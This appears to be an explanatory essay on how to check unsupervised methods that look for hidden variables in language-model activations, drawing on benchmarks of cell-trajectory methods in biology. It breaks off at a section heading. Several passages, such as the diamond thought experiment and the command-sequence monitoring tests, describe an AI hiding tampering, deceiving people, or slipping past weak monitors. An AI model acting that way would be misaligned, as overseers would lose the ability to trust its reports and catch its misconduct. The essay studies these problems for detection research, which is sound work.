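# How to validate unsupervised discovery of internal variables in language models

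## What label-free methods look for and why their results are hard to check

A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next word. For every input, each layer computes a vector called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. Interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, starts from the observation that activations have structure. In many models, for example, the activations for true statements tend to fall on one side of the space and those for false statements on the other. An internal variable is any quantity that activations encode in a way like this, such as whether a statement is true or which day of the week a sentence mentions.

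Single neurons are poor candidates for these variables because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore define a feature more broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space, such as a direction or a curved surface. To count as a feature, the structure must predict when a concept is present and be causally relevant to how the model expresses that concept.

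Researchers usually find an internal variable with labels. For example, a researcher might collect a thousand statements, label each one true or false, record the model's activation for each, and fit a probe, a small classifier that reads the variable from the activation. The probe's accuracy on new statements shows whether the activations carry the information, but not whether the model uses it. A label-free, or unsupervised, method uses the same activations without the labels. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (Prokop and Gelens, 2026) describes supervised learning as mapping known inputs to outputs, and unsupervised learning as searching raw data for latent structure.

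Label-free methods replace labels with an assumption about what the variable looks like. Principal component analysis (PCA), one of the oldest, looks for the direction along which the data vary most. Other methods assume that variables are statistically independent, that only a few are active at a time, or that they obey the rules of logic. The assumption determines what a method finds, so the result is only as good as the match between the assumption and the variable the researcher cares about.

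### Why alignment researchers want to do without labels

Barez and colleagues note that supervised methods are often better than label-free ones at detecting a chosen concept. They recommend label-free methods mainly for exploration, since a supervised probe cannot discover a variable that nobody thought to label. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, have another reason to use label-free methods, because people may be unable to label the variables that matter most to this work.

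One such case is a model containing information that supports its successful predictions but that its users lack. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and that a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. More labels from the same raters would not reveal these errors.

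*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes the difficulty precise with an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery and predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the predicted video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on simple episodes in which people are sure what happened.

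Two different reporters fit that training data. The "direct translator" translates the system's own representation of events into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers on simple episodes, so their training loss is identical, and they differ only where a person would be fooled. Labelling errors favour the human simulator during training, because only it reproduces them.

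The other case is concealment. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding by reflex, and one told to play a liar may just be following instructions. A prompt meant to induce lying may instead change what the model takes to be true, so that its false statement is honest.

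Label-free methods are attractive because labels are scarce, but the same scarcity rules out the obvious check, which is to compare their results with labels. More effort from annotators would not solve this alone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is currently no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows.

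### Three families of methods and a counterpart in biology

Latent-knowledge discovery looks for truth in a model's activations by using logical properties that truth must have. Burns and colleagues complete a question with both answers to form a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", in which one half must be false. They record the activation for each half, then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" halves and the average "No" activation from all the "No" halves. Otherwise, the most obvious difference between the halves would be whether they end in "Yes" or "No". Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), then looks for a direction that gives the two halves opposite and confident probabilities. A simpler method runs PCA on the differences between the halves. The CCS objective does not determine which end of the direction means "Yes",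 so Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations against the correct answers and kept the better one.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes dictionary learning, which does not start from any particular concept, as explaining dense vectors (the activations) by sparse linear combinations of unknown vectors (the features). An activation h is approximately Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. There can be more directions than the layer has dimensions, which matters if the model uses superposition, meaning that it stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns both the dictionary and a quick way of computing the coefficients. Its learned units are called latents. Researchers name a latent by reading the passages on which it fires, but they still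 need to check whether it matches a feature of the model. The idea of sparse factors came from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field treated biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images. Interpretability researchers instead treat artificial neurons as the data and try to find the sparse factors behind them.

Manifold recovery deals with variables that do not fit on a straight line. Days of the week fit better on a circle, because a line from Monday to Sunday puts these neighboring days at opposite ends. A manifold is a curved, low-dimensional shape like this circle. Recovery methods take a set of activations and try to find both the shape and each activation's position on it. Even if a method recovers the circle perfectly, the choice of starting point and direction around it is arbitrary.

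Biologists have a closely related problem. Measuring the activity of all the genes in a cell usually destroys it, so they can't follow a single stem cell this way as it matures. Instead, they take a snapshot of thousands of different cells at different stages. Trajectory inference orders these cells by assuming that cells with similar gene activity are at similar stages, and gives each cell a pseudotime, its position along the process. Monocle, an early method, dates from 2014. Here too, the reversed order fits the snapshot equally well, so biologists need to know which cells come first to choose the direction. But they can establish the stages of some real processes independently, and researchers have tested 45 trajectory inference methods against known answers.

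### When the data allow more than one answer

Statisticians call the ambiguities in these examples failures of identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, essentially defines a quantity as identifiable if the available observations and the method's assumptions together determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of networks. A strategy fails to identify an explanation if two incompatible explanations both meet its standards of validity. In the paper's experiments on small trained networks, many different circuits each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and any given circuit had several valid interpretations.

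A small example shows how this can make a search for truth fail. Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The horizontal axis encodes truth, with +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The vertical axis encodes tone, with +2 for friendly statements and −2 for hostile ones. Half the statements are true, half are friendly, and the two properties are independent, so the activations fall in equal numbers on the four points (±1, ±2).

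The variance is 1 along the truth axis and 4 along the tone axis. Along a direction at angle θ from the truth axis, it is cos²θ + 4 sin²θ = 1 + 3 sin²θ, which is greatest at 90 degrees. The first principal component is therefore the tone axis, which accounts for four fifths of the variance. It classifies truth correctly half the time, whichever way its two labels are assigned.

PCA correctly found the direction of greatest variance here, and more statements would only confirm the result. The error is calling that direction truth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this kind of mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim as a separate failure from non-identifiability. The example becomes a case of non-identifiability if tone shrinks to ±1, because the variance is then 1 in every direction and PCA cannot single one out. If tone shrinks further, to ±½, PCA returns truth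 and classifies every statement correctly, even though the way the activations code truth has not changed.

Independent component analysis makes a better assumption, that the sources are statistically independent, and would recover both axes in this example whatever their scale. It would not show which axis is truth, or which end of that axis is "true". A few labels would settle both questions, because the chance that tone sorts ten randomly chosen labelled statements perfectly, in either orientation, is 1 in 512. But if the labels come only from cases that people can judge correctly, "true" and "what a person would believe" agree on every one of them, and no number of such labels can separate them, which is the same problem as with the two reporters in the diamond story.

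Real activations have thousands of dimensions and far more than two variables, but similar failures occur. Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their experiments that existing label-free methods return whichever feature of the activations is most prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, came close to reproducing the truth-and-tone example with real text. They used political statements with two uncorrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even with a prompt about correctness, nearly every method produced answers that matched leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components.

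### Three questions that need different evidence

Saying that a label-free method "works" can mean that it recovers a variable the researcher already knows, that it scores well, or that it will succeed on a real model where nobody knows the answers. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Testing whether a method recovers a known variable requires ground truth, a correct answer to compare with the method's output. Researchers can generate artificial data with a simulator, a program whose variables they choose, deliberately train a variable into a model, or find real data with independent records. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses such records to test a newer technique for turning activations into readable text. Two of its tests concern the age group of a blog's author and the native language of an essay's writer, both of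 which are on record. The researchers also prompted the model directly with these questions in 32 phrasings, to check that the method was revealing information the model would not output when asked.

An accuracy figure from such a test means little without controls, which are comparisons whose correct result the researcher knows beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues used a probe with random weights as a floor and a probe trained on labels as a ceiling. A stricter control runs the same analysis on a model that has learned nothing. The paper's title refers to a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple probe still read the sentiment of film reviews from it with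 non-trivial accuracy, which cannot have come from anything the model learned.

When the ground truth is unknown, researchers use a proxy metric, a score that stands in for recovery. A common one is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction reproduces. In the truth-and-tone example, tone explains 80 per cent of the variance and truth 20 per cent, so anyone searching for truth who ranked the two directions by this score would pick the wrong one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises the same doubt about scores for how well a latent's firing pattern fits a verbal description. Researchers need to test a proxy metric on data where the true recovery is known before they can count a high score in a method's favour.

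Methods that succeed on test data may also fail in real use. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which uses a model's outputs rather than its activations, found that label-free training can match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks. Canavan and colleagues accept that such methods do well on standard benchmarks, but argue that these benchmarks are often easier than real use. They often contain no feature more prominent than truth, they have equal numbers of true and false examples, and the model can answer every question correctly.

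Canavan and colleagues tested what happens without the second of these by having methods separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were 99 or 100 per cent safe. A monitoring system would probably face a similar mix, since most of its inputs are harmless. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. No method that learned from the unlabelled examples alone exceeded 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated easy task reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

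The researchers could detect those failures because they had the labels. They would have no labels if the task were to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, and Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method could then go undetected until it failed catastrophically.

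## Forty-five methods for ordering cells, tested on known answers

By 2019, biologists had more than 70 trajectory inference methods for ordering cells. The methods often gave contradictory results on the same data, and nobody had compared many of them on many datasets. Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of single-cell trajectory inference methods*, ran 45 methods on 110 real and 229 synthetic datasets, each with a reference trajectory that served as the correct answer. They released their tools as the dynverse software collection, which other researchers have since used to test newer methods.

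Users of trajectory inference, like users of label-free methods on language models, usually have no correct answers to check against, but the benchmark used cells whose order was known or at least well supported. How far its results apply to other cells depends on where the reference trajectories came from and what the scores counted as correct.

### Putting unlike outputs into one format

The 45 methods return different kinds of output. Some give each cell a single pseudotime. Others sort the cells into clusters and connect the clusters. Still others estimate how likely each cell is to end up in each of several final states. Saelens and colleagues converted all these outputs and the reference trajectories into a common trajectory model.

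The model is a network of milestones, which are landmark states such as "stem cell", joined by edges of given lengths. Each cell has percentages that add up to 100 and show where it lies between milestones. Suppose an edge of length 1 runs from a stem-cell milestone to a branching point, and an edge of length 2 runs from there to a mature cell type. A cell that is 40 per cent stem cell and 60 per cent branching point lies 0.4 from the branching point. A cell on the second edge that is 75 per cent branching point and 25 per cent mature lies 0.5 from it. The distance between these two cells along the network, called the geodesic distance, is therefore 0.9. The model also allows regions of "delayed commitment", where a cell lies between three or more milestones.

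Saelens and colleagues converted linear pseudotime outputs into a line between two milestones, and cyclical ones into a ring with three. If a method returned only clusters, they placed every cell exactly on its cluster's milestone, so the method could get no credit for ordering cells within a cluster. They asked the developers of each method to check how they had handled it. About a third responded, and the researchers made improvements based on their comments.

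The shape of the milestone network is the trajectory's topology. The benchmark distinguishes seven types:

- a line
- a cycle
- a bifurcation, where one path splits into two
- a multifurcation, where one path splits into more than two at a single point
- a tree, which can split repeatedly
- a connected graph, whose branches can also rejoin
- a disconnected graph, which consists of separate pieces

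Early methods usually fixed the topology in advance and only placed the cells along it. Most newer methods also infer the topology, which is harder but lets the user find an unexpected shape.

### Where the known answers came from

For the real data, Saelens and colleagues searched a public archive for experiments that had sampled cells from different stages of a process. They called a reference trajectory a gold standard if the original researchers had grouped the cells into stages by something other than gene activity, such as sampling time or physical sorting. All other real references were silver standards. In most of these, the researchers had found the stages by clustering the same gene activity data that the methods would later receive as input.

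A silver standard is thus partly circular. Smolander, Junttila and colleagues (2021), in *scShaper*, note that the original studies used trajectory inference methods to produce the pseudotimes in some of these references. A high score on such a dataset may mean only that a new method agrees with an older one.

Gold standards avoid this problem but contain less detail. They place all the cells of a stage on one milestone, so they cannot show whether a method has ordered the cells within a stage correctly. The connections between stages came from the original studies, where researchers had either validated them or judged them the most likely. Gold standards are also scarce. *scBFA*, a paper on handling technical noise in single-cell data, found 27 real datasets with gold standards in the collection in June 2019. *PHLOWER leverages single-cell multimodal data to infer complex, multi-branching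 cell differentiation trajectories* used 33 of the real datasets with branching trajectories, only 4 of which had gold standards. Independent evidence was therefore scarcest for branching processes, where a method has to get the shape right as well as the order.

Simulators can supply any number of branching trajectories. The benchmark used four, of which dyngen is the most detailed. It starts from a small network of gene modules designed to produce a chosen topology. To make a path split, for example, two modules can repress each other, so that each simulated cell ends up with one of them active and the other silent. The program expands this into a larger gene network, partly with links copied from real ones, and then simulates the activity of each gene over time. The amount x of a gene's product changes at the rate

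dx/dt = m f(y) − λx + noise,

where m is the production rate, f(y) depends on the proteins that regulate the gene, and λ is the rate of decay. After 32 runs of the network, the program samples cells from different moments and adds measurement errors, including "dropouts", in which an active gene appears as zero.

Even for simulated cells, the researchers had to compute the correct positions. The cells move through the process at different speeds, so simulation time does not give a cell's position. The researchers used an algorithm that stretches and compresses time to align each run with the expected sequence of module activity. The resulting reference positions are estimates, though much better informed than any estimate a method could make from the snapshot.

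The other simulators are simpler. Splatter draws curved paths between states of gene activity, PROSSTT mixes programs of gene activity that drift randomly along the trajectory, and dyntoy spreads random gradients of activity over a random shape. PROSSTT crashed so often that only 19 of its 50 planned datasets were usable. Saelens and colleagues matched the synthetic datasets to ten representative real ones in properties such as the number of cells, the number of genes that change and the rate of dropouts. As later critics argued, a simulator can match all of these properties and still leave out things that matter in real cells.

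### Four scores for four kinds of error

The benchmark uses four accuracy metrics because a predicted trajectory can have the right shape but misplace the cells, or order the cells correctly but miss a branch.

The topology score, called the Hamming-Ipsen-Mikhailov (HIM) score, compares the two milestone networks by combining a measure of how much their edge lengths differ with a measure of how similarly their milestones are connected. It doesn't use the cells' positions.

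The branch score measures whether the same cells end up together on a branch. It compares each reference branch with each predicted branch by dividing the number of cells they share by the number found in either. Recovery is the average of the reference branches' highest values, and relevance is the same average for the predicted branches. The score is the harmonic mean of recovery and relevance.

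Suppose 50 cells lie on a trunk and 25 on each of two arms, and a method puts all 100 on one line. The line's overlap is 0.5 with the trunk and 0.25 with each arm, so the recovery is 0.33. The relevance is 0.5, because the line best matches the trunk. Together, these give a branch score of 0.4.

The position score measures how well a method places cells by comparing the geodesic distances between them in the reference and predicted trajectories. The benchmark picks 100 "waypoint" cells from each trajectory, measures the distance from each waypoint to every other cell in both trajectories, and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, so stretching the whole trajectory does not change it.

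The last score concerns the genes whose activity changes along a trajectory, which are usually what biologists want to find. A random forest, a machine-learning method, relates gene activity to the cells' distances from the milestones and gives each gene an importance. The score is the correlation between the importances in the reference and those in the prediction, weighted toward the genes most important in the reference.

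Saelens and colleagues chose these four metrics from a larger set of candidates, which they tested first. They wrote down rules that a good metric should obey, altered the trajectories of datasets in known ways, and compared each metric's value before and after. For instance, moving cells to the wrong places should lower a position score, and removing a branch should lower a topology score. The choice was not obvious even to specialists, as the researchers replaced three of the four metrics between their preprint and the final paper. Interpretability researchers also have to test and choose among the scores they use to rank sparse autoencoders.

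Each of the chosen metrics still misses some errors. Smolander, Junttila and Elo (2023) point out in *Cell-connectivity-guided trajectory inference from single-cell data* that any two linear trajectories get a perfect topology score of 1, even if they have nothing else in common. When a method that can only produce lines runs on linear data, the branch score is always 1 as well, so the method gets two of its four scores without inferring anything. If its position and gene scores are both a mediocre 0.5, the geometric mean of all four is (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^¼, or about 0.71.

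*Beyond Visual Inspection* (2025) continues this work with a set of metrics meant to distinguish between failures, such as scrambling a cell's immediate neighbours and putting whole branches in the wrong order.

### Why a reversed order gets a perfect score

Take five cells, A to E, whose true positions along a line are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A method places them at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so it has the process running backwards. The true distance between A and B is 1, and so is the predicted distance. For A and E, both distances are 4. In general, a cell at position x moves to 4 − x, and the distance between any two cells stays the same:

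|(4 − x) − (4 − y)| = |x − y|.

All ten pairwise distances agree, so the position score is a perfect 1. The reversal doesn't lower the other three scores either. The shape is still a line, all the cells are still on the same branch, and a gene that rises steadily along the true path falls steadily along the predicted one, so it counts as equally important in both.

Suppose a second method gets A and B right but reverses the last three cells, so that the five positions are 0, 1, 4, 3 and 2. Cells B and C, which are neighbours, are now 3 apart, and the rank correlation over the ten pairs falls to about 0.31. If the benchmark had correlated the positions instead, the second method would have scored 0.6 and the fully reversed order −1. The distance-based score ranks the fully reversed order higher, because it measures whether a method has recovered the order in either direction.

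That is reasonable to test, because the direction of the ordering has to come from outside the snapshot. A biologist may know which cells are the stem cells, or when the experimenters took each sample. Totem, a method introduced by Smolander, Junttila and Elo, picks a starting point at random, which the user can then correct. Burns and colleagues similarly allowed for an unknown direction in contrast-consistent search by scoring both readings of it.

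Testing whether a method gets the direction right requires another score. *FIERCE*, which introduces a method for reconstructing trajectories, used dyngen to simulate cells with a known direction. It then measured how well gene activity in each method's computed order followed the known rise and fall of key regulator genes. This tests direction because reversing the order would turn each rise into a fall.

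### From individual scores to a ranking

Some datasets are harder than others, so Saelens and colleagues first standardised the scores on each dataset across all the methods. To keep the many linear datasets from dominating the result, they then averaged the scores over datasets with the same topology type and source, then over sources, and finally over topology types. When averaging over sources, they gave more weight to silver-standard and synthetic sources whose scores correlated more closely with those on gold-standard data.

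They combined the four metrics by taking their geometric mean, which a single bad score lowers more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that scores 0.9 on three metrics and 0.1 on the fourth gets 0.52, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.7.

Because the scores were standardised, a method with a high overall score did better than its competitors but may still have been far from the truth. A method also got zero on a dataset if it crashed, ran for more than an hour or needed more than 16 gigabytes of memory, so a slow but accurate method could rank below a fast but mediocre one.

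Some methods could not run without prior information, so the researchers gave them part of the answer from the reference trajectory. Some needed only a starting cell, but others needed the complete grouping of cells into stages. Their results therefore measure how well they perform with correct information. In practice, a biologist's guess about the stages may be wrong, and Saelens and colleagues warn that wrong prior information can bias the trajectory towards current beliefs.

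### Simple baselines and a missing control

The benchmark included three simple methods as controls, to test whether the added complexity of specialised methods improves accuracy. Each control takes only a few lines of code. The first uses the first principal component as the pseudotime. The second plots the cells on the first two components and orders them by their angle around the centre, which gives a cycle. The third clusters the cells after a principal component analysis and connects the clusters by the shortest possible tree. Many published methods use refined versions of this third approach.

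According to Smolander and colleagues, the first-principal-component baseline ranked among the top three of the 12 linear methods in the comparison, so at least nine ranked below it. One likely reason is that the biological process is also the largest source of variation in many of these datasets, so the assumption behind principal component analysis holds. In the earlier example of truth and tone, the same assumption led to the wrong variable.

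These baselines give a minimum score to beat on data that contain a trajectory, and all 339 datasets contained one. The benchmark therefore could not measure how often a method reports a trajectory among cells that are not going through any process. Saelens and colleagues had listed such a test as future work in the preprint. It would serve the same purpose as putting the dead salmon in the brain scanner. Without it, a user cannot tell from the benchmark whether a smooth path through the data is evidence that a process exists.

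### No method was best everywhere

Performance varied greatly between datasets, and even the methods that can infer most of the seven topologies were not the best on all of them. The metrics often disagreed, so the most accurate method depends on which kind of accuracy is needed. Monocle and a version of PAGA that returns trees did better at inferring the topology. Slingshot, which connects clusters into a tree and then fits smooth curves through them, did better at ordering the cells and assigning them to branches.

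Much of the variation in performance depended on the trajectory's topology. Slingshot typically did better on simple shapes, while PAGA, pCreode and RaceID/StemID scored higher on trees and more complex shapes. Slingshot also tended to return few branches, whereas PAGA, pCreode and Monocle DDRTree tended to return complex topologies. A method's success on trees may therefore come partly from a tendency to return complex shapes. Methods repeatedly over- or underestimated a trajectory's complexity, even when a person could easily see its shape on a two-dimensional plot of the data.

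To check whether the synthetic data favoured the same methods as the real data, Saelens and colleagues compared the methods' overall scores on each source of data with their scores on real data with gold standards. The correlations lay between 0.5 and 0.9, and they concluded that the synthetic data were relevant and the gold standards accurate. The agreement is some evidence that the synthetic data were relevant, because a simulator that had nothing in common with real cells would be unlikely to favour the same methods. But at a correlation of 0.5, one set of scores accounts for only 25 per cent of the variance in the other, compared with 81 per cent at 0.9. The correlations also don't measure absolute accuracy, and could be high even if every method did much worse on real cells.

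### What a set of methods can do together

Because different methods succeeded on different datasets, Saelens and colleagues calculated how often at least one method in a combination would produce a "top model". They defined this as a result whose overall score was at least 95 per cent of the best score any method achieved on that dataset. They left out methods that need strong prior information, such as the grouping of the cells. The best single method produced a top model on about 27 per cent of the datasets (weighted in the same way as the ranking). They then added methods one at a time. With seven methods, at least one produced a top model 74 per cent of the time.

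The 74 per cent is an upper limit on what a user would get from running these seven methods, because the user would have to recognise the best of the seven results. The researchers could do this only because they had the answers. They also selected the methods using the same datasets they used to calculate the figure, so it may be lower on new data. In about a quarter of cases, none of the seven came close to the best available result.

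One way to choose a result without knowing the answer is to take the one that agrees most with the others. Saelens and colleagues did this for a few example datasets by computing the position score between each pair of predictions and picking the prediction with the highest average. Such agreement is better evidence when the methods differ more. SCORPIUS, Embeddr and Slingshot all fit principal curves, which are smooth lines through the middle of the data. Smolander and colleagues note that the usual algorithm for fitting these curves can do poorly on complicated paths such as spirals. The three programs may therefore agree on a path because they make the same error.

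A method can also do the combining itself. scShaper clusters the cells many times with different numbers of clusters, computes an order from each clustering, discards the orders that do not correlate with the rest and averages the remainder. It had the best overall score in its developers' tests on the benchmark's 69 linear datasets. Totem applies a similar idea to trees and compares up to 10,000 clusterings. Its developers found that it beat Slingshot and a newer method, TinGa, on branching trajectories, but that Slingshot was still the best of the three on linear ones. The best choice therefore still depended on the topology, which the user may not know.

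### Stability under small changes

Saelens and colleagues also tested whether each method gives similar results on similar data. On some of the datasets, they ran each method ten times, each time on a random 95 per cent of the cells and 95 per cent of the genes. They then used the four accuracy metrics to compare the resulting trajectories with each other. This check needs no reference trajectory, so a user can run it on cells whose order is unknown.

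Running a method twice on the same data would have been a poor test of stability. In a blog post about the project, Saelens and colleagues report that quite a few programs "fake stability" by resetting the random number generator to the same state at every run. Such a program always returns the same output for the same input, but removing a few cells may still change the output completely.

Methods with a fixed topology were generally very stable because they have less room to vary. Among those that infer the topology, Slingshot was more stable than PAGA, which was more stable than pCreode and Monocle DDRTree. Slingshot's stability may again partly reflect its preference for simple shapes. A method that always returned the same straight line would be perfectly stable but usually wrong. So while instability is a good reason to doubt a result, stability isn't enough to show that the method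 has found the right variable.

### Advice for cells whose order is unknown

The paper's guidelines for users start from the expected topology, because performance depended so heavily on topology. They recommend different methods for a cycle than for a tree, and an online tool also takes into account dataset size and available prior information. The researchers also scored each program on its documentation, code and testing, and found no clear relation between these scores and accuracy, so even well-made software needs to be tested on known answers.

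Saelens and colleagues consider it critical to confirm a trajectory, and any hypothesis based on it, with several methods. They also recommend trying a method that makes weaker assumptions about the topology, even when the user thinks the topology is known. If the user expects a line and a method that can also return trees finds one, that is additional evidence for the line, which a method restricted to lines could not provide. If the method returns something more complicated, the biology may be more complicated than the user thought, but given the errors in the benchmark, the method may also be adding branches that do not exist.

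Smolander and colleagues write in their paper on Totem that a popular approach is to try different methods and settings until one gives a trajectory that makes biological sense. This uses the biologist's knowledge, but it weakens the result as evidence, because someone who keeps searching until the output matches an expectation will often succeed even if the expectation is false. Smolander and colleagues therefore advise users not to rely on a single automatically generated trajectory and to check it against marker genes, whose activity is known to mark particular cell types or stages.

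## What simulated cells left out and what lineage tracing showed

The benchmark of 45 trajectory inference methods gave only indirect evidence that its simulated cells were realistic enough. Biologists have since compared simulated and real cells directly. They have also tracked families of real cells as they mature, which lets them check predicted fates against actual ones.

### How closely simulators imitate real data

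*A benchmark study of simulation methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Cao, Yang and Yang, 2021) compared 12 simulators using 35 real datasets and found that they differed in how well they reproduced the data's properties. *The shaky foundations of simulating single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Crowell, Morillo Leonardo and colleagues, 2023) also examined whether the simulators' flaws change which analysis methods look best.

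Crowell and colleagues tested 16 simulators whose settings are estimated from a real dataset. They used the simulators to imitate subsets of 12 published datasets, then compared the simulated data with the originals. They compared properties of genes, such as how much each one varies, and properties of cells, such as how many genes are active in each cell and how similar the cells are to one another. For each property, they measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For example, if 30 per cent of the real cells but 50 per cent of the simulated ones have fewer than 2,000 active genes, the gap is at least 0.2.

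The simulators generally reproduced the properties of cells poorly, and the correlations between cells worst of all. Some got each group of cells roughly right but not the relations between groups. Thirteen of the benchmark studies that Crowell and colleagues surveyed had used Splatter, one of the four simulators in the trajectory benchmark, but it ranked in the middle on most properties.

Most of the simulators could imitate only one uniform group of cells. To get several groups, the user has to choose how many genes differ between them and by how much, and these choices may not resemble real biology. A few simulators learn the differences between groups from real data, but then the user loses part of the ground truth because they no longer know exactly which genes differ.

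### More realistic simulators did not always rank methods better

Crowell and colleagues then ran nine clustering methods on eight real datasets with annotated cell types and on simulated copies of them, and scored how well the clusters matched the cell types. Scores were consistently higher on the simulated data for every simulator. Errors in the annotations of the real cells could explain some of this gap. But the methods' rankings on simulated data also correlated only weakly with their rankings on real data, and rankings from different simulators correlated weakly with each other.

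The results were better for batch correction, which removes differences between samples. For most simulators, the scores of six correction methods on simulated data correlated well with their scores on real data. So a simulator can be good enough for one task and misleading for another.

The most realistic simulator was also not always the best one for comparing methods. Muscat was among the best at imitating real data, but its rankings of methods were rather inconsistent with those from real data. SPsimSeq was mediocre at imitation, yet it gave the most faithful ranking of batch correction methods. Crowell and colleagues conclude that nobody knows in general which properties a simulator has to reproduce for a given comparison. Matching real data on many statistics is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can be used to identify the right method.

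The study did not cover dyngen or PROSSTT, two simulators that produce trajectories. Both build cells wholly or partly from settings the user chooses, so there is no real dataset to compare their output with. It is still unknown whether their trajectories are realistic.

### What simulation can do that real data cannot

Crowell and colleagues still call simulations indispensable. Sorting cells in the laboratory can establish their types, but not the full list of genes that truly differ between the types. A simulator provides that list. *Systematic evaluation with practical guidelines for single-cell and spatially resolved transcriptomics data*, a later evaluation of simulators, adds that users can adjust a simulator's parameters to create the cases they want to test.

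Simulation can also isolate one cause of failure. Van den Berge, Roux de Bézieux and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory-based differential expression analysis for single-cell sequencing data*, introduced tradeSeq, a program that tests for genes whose activity changes along a trajectory or differs between its branches. They tried it on ten simulated datasets in which one path splits into two. Slingshot recovered the correct shape in all ten, but Monocle 2 missed the split in three and put it in the wrong place in four others. If a gene test gives bad results after Monocle 2 has ordered the cells, either the test or the ordering may be at fault.

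Van den Berge and colleagues also gave the gene tests the true order of the cells from the simulator. The tradeSeq test that compares whole patterns of activity still outperformed its two competitors, so its advantage did not depend on receiving a better order. This experiment is impossible with real cells whose true order is unknown.

They acknowledged that their simulated datasets were "relatively clean" but considered them useful for ranking methods. Crowell and colleagues' clustering results give reason for caution about such rankings. Simulated data can be less realistic for finding faults than for ranking methods, because a gene test that fails on clean data with the correct order is unlikely to work on messier data.

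### Different processes can produce the same snapshot

Better simulators and more accurate measurements would not be enough to identify the process that produced a snapshot of cells. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, showed that many different processes are compatible with even perfect data from a single moment.

Suppose a tissue always contains 100 cells at each of three stages, A, B and C. Each day, ten new cells might enter at A, ten move from A to B, ten from B to C, and ten leave from C. But the cells could also move in the opposite direction, with ten entering at C and ten leaving from A each day, and a snapshot of the tissue would look the same.

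Knowing where cells enter and leave would settle the direction, but not how individual cells behave. Ten cells a day might move from A to B, or thirty might move forward while twenty move back. If C is also next to A, the cells might instead go round in a circle, with none entering or leaving. The 100 cells at B might all be undecided between two fates, or 50 might already be committed to each because of something that gene activity doesn't reveal, such as their location in the tissue.

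Weinreb and colleagues derive the first three ambiguities from an equation that keeps account of cells:

∂c/∂t = −∇·(cv) + Rc.

Here c is the density of cells at a point in the space of gene activity, and v is their average velocity there. R is the net rate at which cells appear or disappear, for example by dividing, dying or moving into or out of the tissue. The snapshot provides only c. Different assumptions about R lead to different velocities. Even with R fixed, adding a circular flow that leaves the density unchanged gives another solution. The average velocity also does not show how much individual cells differ from it.

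Their own method, population balance analysis, gets a single answer by assuming that a cell's measured state determines the probabilities of its future states, that there are no oscillations, and that the user can estimate R and the amount of randomness from other sources. In a simulated process with two possible fates, its predictions of both fate and timing correlated with the truth at about 0.96 when these estimates were correct. With fivefold errors in the estimates, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for timing but fell as low as 0.77 for fate.

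The method did much worse in a simulation that broke one of its assumptions. The cells' genes oscillated until each cell escaped to one of two stable states. The method correctly identified the cells that had already committed to a state, but it could not predict the fates of the cells that were still oscillating, and it underestimated how long they would keep oscillating. It could not detect the broken assumption from the snapshot.

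Weinreb and colleagues also applied the method to 3,803 mouse blood progenitors, the immature cells that give rise to blood and immune cells. They compared its predictions with six older studies in which biologists isolated types of progenitor and observed what they became. The correlation was 0.91 after they excluded one of the 12 progenitor populations, for which the prediction disagreed with the original study. They justified this by citing newer studies that supported the prediction. The older experiments also measured the fates of whole populations, so agreement with them does not show that the method can predict what an individual cell will become.

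### Barcodes that reveal what cells become

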